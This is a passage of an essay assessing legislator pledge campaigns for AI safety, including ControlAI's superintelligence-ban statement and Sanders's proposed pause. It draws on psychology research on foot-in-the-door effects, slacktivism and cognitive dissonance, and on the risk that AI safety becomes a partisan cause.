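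A headline number can also make support look stronger than it is. The "more than 100 lawmakers" in Hersey's headline included peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and a minister could reply that ControlAI's 44 MPs were only 7% of the Commons. Ministers could infer that a climate bill would pass easily once 412 MPs had signed the Big Ask's motion, but they can infer from 44 signatures that a ban on superintelligence would fail without their help. A small total is therefore most useful early in a campaign, when people are surprised that any legislators have signed.

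Signatories can also influence their own voters. Broockman and Butler, in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, ran field experiments in which constituents adopted positions their legislators had told them about, even when given little justification. A name on ControlAI's website will reach few constituents, but a signatory could explain the position in a newsletter. Most voters already favour safety rules, so the newsletter would need to make them care about the subject.

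### Making politicians answer

Asking politicians to sign something can reveal who would rather avoid the question. In August 2026, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reported that, of nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates asked about Bernie Sanders's proposed pause, only one directly answered whether they supported it. Sanders had called on AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" and would soon announce a bill to ban superintelligence.

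About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on halting the technology. Ro Khanna didn't address the proposal directly but said that AI should develop in line with the principles in Pope Leo's first encyclical on the subject. Rahm Emanuel came closest to criticising the proposal: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

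None of them endorsed the pause, but almost nobody attacked it. They may have thought that opposing it would be unpopular, or that they could safely wait until after the midterms. Silence was also easy because so many candidates failed to reply that none stood out. A campaign could make silence more uncomfortable by asking again every few months and publishing the names of those who don't reply beside the answers, as Americans for Tax Reform does with its list of non-signers.

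An unpopular proposal can also become respectable. According to Axios, Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centres in late 2025, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected it. By August 2026, the Republican nominees for a Michigan Senate seat and for governor of Pennsylvania both wanted some kind of pause, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres. Sanders may have helped to make the idea familiar, but voters probably mattered more. In a Fox News poll, 70% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. People do not yet have anything so local to object to about superintelligence.

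Pressing for an answer can also backfire. A candidate who has never thought about superintelligence may give whichever answer seems safest and then feel obliged to defend it for years. ControlAI reduces this risk by offering a briefing before it asks for a signature. By December, the front-runners for 2028 had already taken clearly different positions on AI, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Vice President JD Vance has argued since early 2025 that excessive regulation would hold America back, and in September he said that AI companies' calls for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse".

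### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

ControlAI usually asks for a signature first and for speeches, amendments or bills later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Agreeing to a small request is supposed to make people more likely to agree to a large one.

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, tested whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those with no earlier contact agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different caller had asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Petitions had a smaller effect. Among people first asked to sign one about safe driving, 48% accepted the large sign, and the figure was almost the same if the petition was about keeping California beautiful.

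Selection cannot easily explain these results, because the researchers chose whom to ask for the small favour. They suggested that people who agreed began to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with good causes.

Later researchers have found the technique less powerful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland. Reviews that combine many studies tend to find small effects, and no one has found one as large as the original.

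Small public acts may be especially weak. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that people who had shown token support for a cause in public later gave less help than people who had shown it privately. In one study, the researchers offered people a poppy before Canada's Remembrance Day and then asked them to donate to veterans. Those who wore the poppy gave less than those who received it hidden in an envelope. The researchers argue that public support satisfies the wish to look good, while private support makes people think about their own values. Public supporters were more willing to help if they already felt closely connected to the cause.

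Lee and Hsieh (2013) got a more hopeful result from an online experiment, in which people who signed a petition were more likely to donate to a related charity. But participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more from the start.

None of these experiments involved legislators, who sign things as part of their job and may not think a signature reflects much about who they are. Kristofferson and colleagues' findings seem the more relevant in that legislators sign publicly and care a great deal about their image. They are less relevant in that the larger acts ControlAI requests, such as speaking in a debate, are also public, so a legislator who wants to look good still has a reason to do them. Neither line of research included anything like pressure from a party whip, and refusing a garden sign would not have affected a participant's career.

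ControlAI's record doesn't show whether signing a pledge makes legislators more likely to take further action. Sobel moved from a signature to an amendment and then a bill, but at most a quarter of the MPs on the list sponsored the amendment. The group could test this by asking a random half of the legislators it briefs to sign, and then asking both halves to put a written question to ministers. About 32 legislators in each half would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as that of Freedman and Fraser's safe-driving petition, but not the smaller effects found in later studies.

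Giving a speech might change a legislator's mind more than signing a pledge does. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are supposed to feel when they act against their beliefs. In a classic test of it, researchers ask participants to write an essay defending a view they reject, and those who feel free to refuse are expected to change their minds more. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* found no significant difference between participants with more and less choice, but attitudes did differ between those who argued for the unwelcome view and those who wrote about something neutral. Campaigners might therefore do better to ask a hesitant MP for a short article in the MP's own words than to rely on a signature.

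### Possible harms

A signature can give a legislator an excuse to do nothing else. An MP who receives letters about superintelligence can reply that they have signed ControlAI's statement, and many constituents will be satisfied. ControlAI's briefings have led to far fewer public statements than signatures, which is consistent with this worry, but most of the silent signatories would probably have said nothing even if they hadn't signed. The campaign can make the excuse less convincing by publishing what each signatory has done since signing.

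Another danger is that AI safety becomes one party's cause. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* describes a Washington Post analysis of American candidates' websites in 2026. Democrats made up 90% of the candidates who raised broad harms from AI, while Republicans made up 76% of those who linked AI to China and national security. A pledge signed almost entirely by Democrats, like the AI Pact, could widen this gap, especially if legislators look mainly for signers from their own party before joining.

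The division between the parties isn't complete. In September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for curbs on AI, although their policy proposals were far apart (Javaid and Huo, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* also described a debate that did not fit the usual split between left and right. Campaigners could keep the debate from splitting along party lines by waiting to publish a list of signers until it included several from each party, though they would lose some early publicity.

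Support from only one party is a bigger problem in the US than in Britain. A British party with a majority can pass a law by itself, so a campaign there might accept losing the opposition's support in return for a firm manifesto promise. A campaign in the US would usually need both parties to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

Pledges could also commit politicians to a policy that turns out to be unwise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that halting AI development could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Patel asks "Pause to do what?", a question similar to Emanuel's. If Patel is right, a legislator who had promised to vote for a pause would have to either break the promise or make the danger worse.

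Most existing AI pledges are too vague to lock signers into a mistaken position, and voters often forgive a politician who gives a good reason for changing position. The risk grows as campaigns write firmer pledges, because a promise that is easier to enforce is also harder to abandon if it proves mistaken. Campaigns could limit the damage by asking legislators to promise a procedure instead of a policy, for example to support holding a recorded vote on superintelligence every year. Signers would have to take a public position each time, but they could change it as the evidence changed.

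Public pressure may also annoy the officials whose help a campaign needs. A minister who first learns of a letter to the prime minister from the news may be less willing to share a draft bill with the letter's organisers. Other AI safety groups could suffer too if officials don't distinguish between them. There is little direct evidence of this, although Nyhan and Reifler's warning letters suggest that legislators can resent being watched.

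ControlAI had little access to lose. Its public campaign may have gained it some, since Narayan agreed to meet Sobel and Ward after they had argued for the shutdown amendment in the Commons. A group that already advises officials privately has more access to lose, and might reasonably leave collecting signatures to others.
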